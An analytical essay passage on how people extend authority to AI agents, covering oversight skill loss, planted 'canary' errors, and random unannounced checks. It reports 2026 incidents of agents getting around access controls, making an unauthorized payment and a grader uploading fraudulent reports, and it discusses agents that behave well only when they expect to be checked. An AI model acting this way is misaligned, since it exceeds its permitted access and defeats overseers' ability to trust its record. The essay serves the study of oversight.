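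Something similar might work for AI agents. A company could count how often an agent attempts a forbidden action that a second safeguard blocks, and multiply that rate by the safeguard's own failure rate. But the safeguard is often another AI, which may have learned from much the same data. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for another.

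An aircraft engine runs in much the same way three hours from an airport as one hour from it, so its record on routes near airports carries over to routes farther from them. Sending payments is a new task for an AI agent that has only drafted them, so its drafting record provides less evidence of how it will perform.

### What would slow the handover

Liability would probably slow formal permission more than it slows trust. A firm that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to require a person's signature on large payments long after its staff trust the agent. The length of this delay is hard to predict because it depends on how courts and insurers divide the losses. The delay may also be only formal, because a person can keep signing payments after they stop reading them.

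Regulation has the same weakness. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement can keep a person in the job, but it is harder to make sure that the person's ability survives years of having little to correct. The paper argues that nobody has worked out how much of this ability an organization needs, how long it lasts or how long it takes to rebuild.

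Organizations can also distrust other people's evidence. In the 1990s, the FAA let Boeing's new 777 fly routes up to 180 minutes from the nearest suitable airport from its first day in service, because Boeing had persuaded it that extensive testing could replace a year of experience. European authorities started the same aircraft at 120 minutes and asked their airlines for the year of experience. A cautious bank might likewise want its own experience with an AI agent, even if many other banks already use it.

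Visible errors make people much slower to extend authority to a mediocre system, as the forecasters who abandoned a better model showed. Errors would delay people much less with a consistently excellent AI, because it would make so few.

### What would speed it up

Competition pushed the airlines to use twin-engine aircraft. In 1985, a Boeing 767 burned about 3.2 tonnes less fuel per hour than the three-engine aircraft it replaced on the route from Boston to Paris, and Trans World Airlines spent $2.6 million per aircraft to qualify its 767s. A firm whose rivals let AI agents work without approval may feel the same pressure. It would push the firm to give its own agents more permission, whether or not anyone trusted them more.

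Workload mainly affects how much people check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents produce plans, actions and results faster than a person can meaningfully review them. If the bookkeeper's agent goes from 20 tasks a day to 200, a bookkeeper who still checks 20 will see a tenth of the work.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that the more an agent does, the less its supervisor practices the skills needed to oversee it. Supervising an agent takes knowledge of the work, attention and a habit of looking for evidence, and people keep these up by doing the work themselves. The idea comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

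If the bookkeeper weighs trust against self-confidence, as the pasteurization operators did, skill loss could speed the handover even if trust doesn't rise. Skill loss also makes the decision hard to reverse, because after a failure there may be nobody left who can do the job well.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in the AI's training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users lower their standards and approve whatever reads smoothly, later versions may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

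The paper argues for a position and does not measure how fast any of this happens. Much of its evidence on skill comes from self-reports or from studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, rather than from tests of supervisors before and after a year of work with agents. This evidence makes it plausible that the bookkeeper would lose skill, but it doesn't show how quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize an action partway through a plan. This distinction is fair for live supervision, but it applies less to the bookkeeper, who can read a finished invoice at leisure.

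One proposed remedy is the *canary*, a known error that an organization plants in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. A reviewer who misses it could be given a break, different duties or retraining. Canaries would also add some failures to a record that has almost none. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against the people they test. They also suggest having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which reduces output but maintains their skill.

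### The 2026 incidents and the release of Dots

The life-support students lost much of their trust in the diagnostic aid after its first wrong diagnosis. If the public reacted to AI companies in the same way, we would expect users or companies to have given agents less authority for a while after a series of disclosed failures.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorized payment from it.

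*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about seven weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended access to its Dots agents from subscribers paying $100 a month to the much larger group paying $20. At first sight, this is the opposite of what the first-failure effect predicts.

The sequence does not show that the disclosures had little or no effect. The laboratory finding concerns the people who use a system, but OpenAI made this decision, and it had its own reasons. It said that its models had become cheaper to run and that early subscribers had helped it make Dots more reliable, and it was also competing with Meta's assistant, Muse. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that when Dots launched in September, chief executive Sam Altman explained the limited release partly by the computing power they needed. If OpenAI had planned to expand as soon as costs fell, it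 would have done so with or without the incidents.

Without the incidents, OpenAI might have opened Dots earlier or asked for fewer approvals, but nobody knows. Wider access still came with limits on authority. Ortiz reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature still need the user's approval.

Most subscribers also had not seen the failures. At most, they could have read about models that misbehaved in OpenAI's training and testing, whereas the laboratory evidence concerns failures that people watched happen. A better test would use OpenAI's records of existing users. If the first-failure effect carried over, some users should have disconnected their email or bank accounts in the days after a disclosure, and those whose Dot had made a visible mistake should have been more likely to do so.

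Most of the 19 incidents dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It learned of the unauthorized payment, made on 26 June, only in September. A count of the failures known in July would therefore have made the agents' record look much cleaner than it was.

OpenAI had relied partly on other AI models to grade its agents' work. Forlini reports that in the hospital case, the automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct. In October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such training and testing.

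### Systems that behave differently when watched

The experiments differ most from the case of a highly capable AI in why the machines failed. A pump in the simulated pasteurizer failed on trial 26 because the experimenters had programmed it to, and it would have failed whether or not the operator was watching. The operators could therefore treat the trials they watched as a fair sample of all trials.

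An AI system may be able to tell when someone is likely to check its work. One bookkeeping agent might do every task correctly, while another does so only when it expects a check and otherwise takes shortcuts. If a reviewer initially gives the second kind a 1% chance and sees only tasks on which the agent expected a check, the chance is still 1% after 750 perfect results, because both kinds would have produced them. The same results would almost rule out an agent that failed at random on 1% of tasks.

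Both agents would also earn trust at the same speed, because people respond to performance and such a record doesn't reveal an agent's purpose. As the bookkeeper's trust grew, checks would become rarer, and the second agent would have more chances to behave differently.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a scoring program that misses a cheat rewards it, which makes similar cheats more likely. Without any hidden plan, a system trained this way could learn to be careful where graders check and careless elsewhere, much as the Tesla drivers learned when they needed a hand on the wheel.

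Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for thinking severe hidden misalignment unlikely, including experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, an examination of how the company trained its current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. By the rule for successive products, the good behaviour of a few earlier models would be weak evidence on its own.

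METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

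This judgement differs in kind from the ones people made in the trust experiments. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals and whether or not anyone is watching, but only while its capabilities remain limited. In the bookkeeper's reasoning, by contrast, each sign of greater ability is another reason to hand over more work.

The review also has limits, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change their conclusions during that process.

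Varied, unannounced checks are a good answer to the problem of an agent behaving well only when watched. If an agent cannot tell which tasks someone will check, it cannot save its good behaviour for them. If a random sample of 300 tasks out of 10,000 then contains no failures, it supports an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for all 10,000, whatever the agent's purpose.

An agent that usually recognizes checks may still miss some. If it has an independent 2% chance of mistaking each check for an unwatched task, and misbehaves whenever it does, the rule of three gives about a 95% chance that 150 checks would catch it at least once. Companies can also keep logs and search them months later, as Anthropic did, so they may still find an action that nobody watched at the time.

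The reply works less well if all the checks share a feature that gives them away, such as invented company names, because the agent's mistakes would then no longer be independent and it might never make one. It also does little about an agent that would misbehave only when the stakes were unusually high. An ordinary sample of invoices may include no such occasion, so testers have to build convincing ones. The bookkeeper can check invoices at random but has no realistic way to stage a tempting fraud, and would have to rely on the company or an outside evaluator to do it and publish what the agent did.
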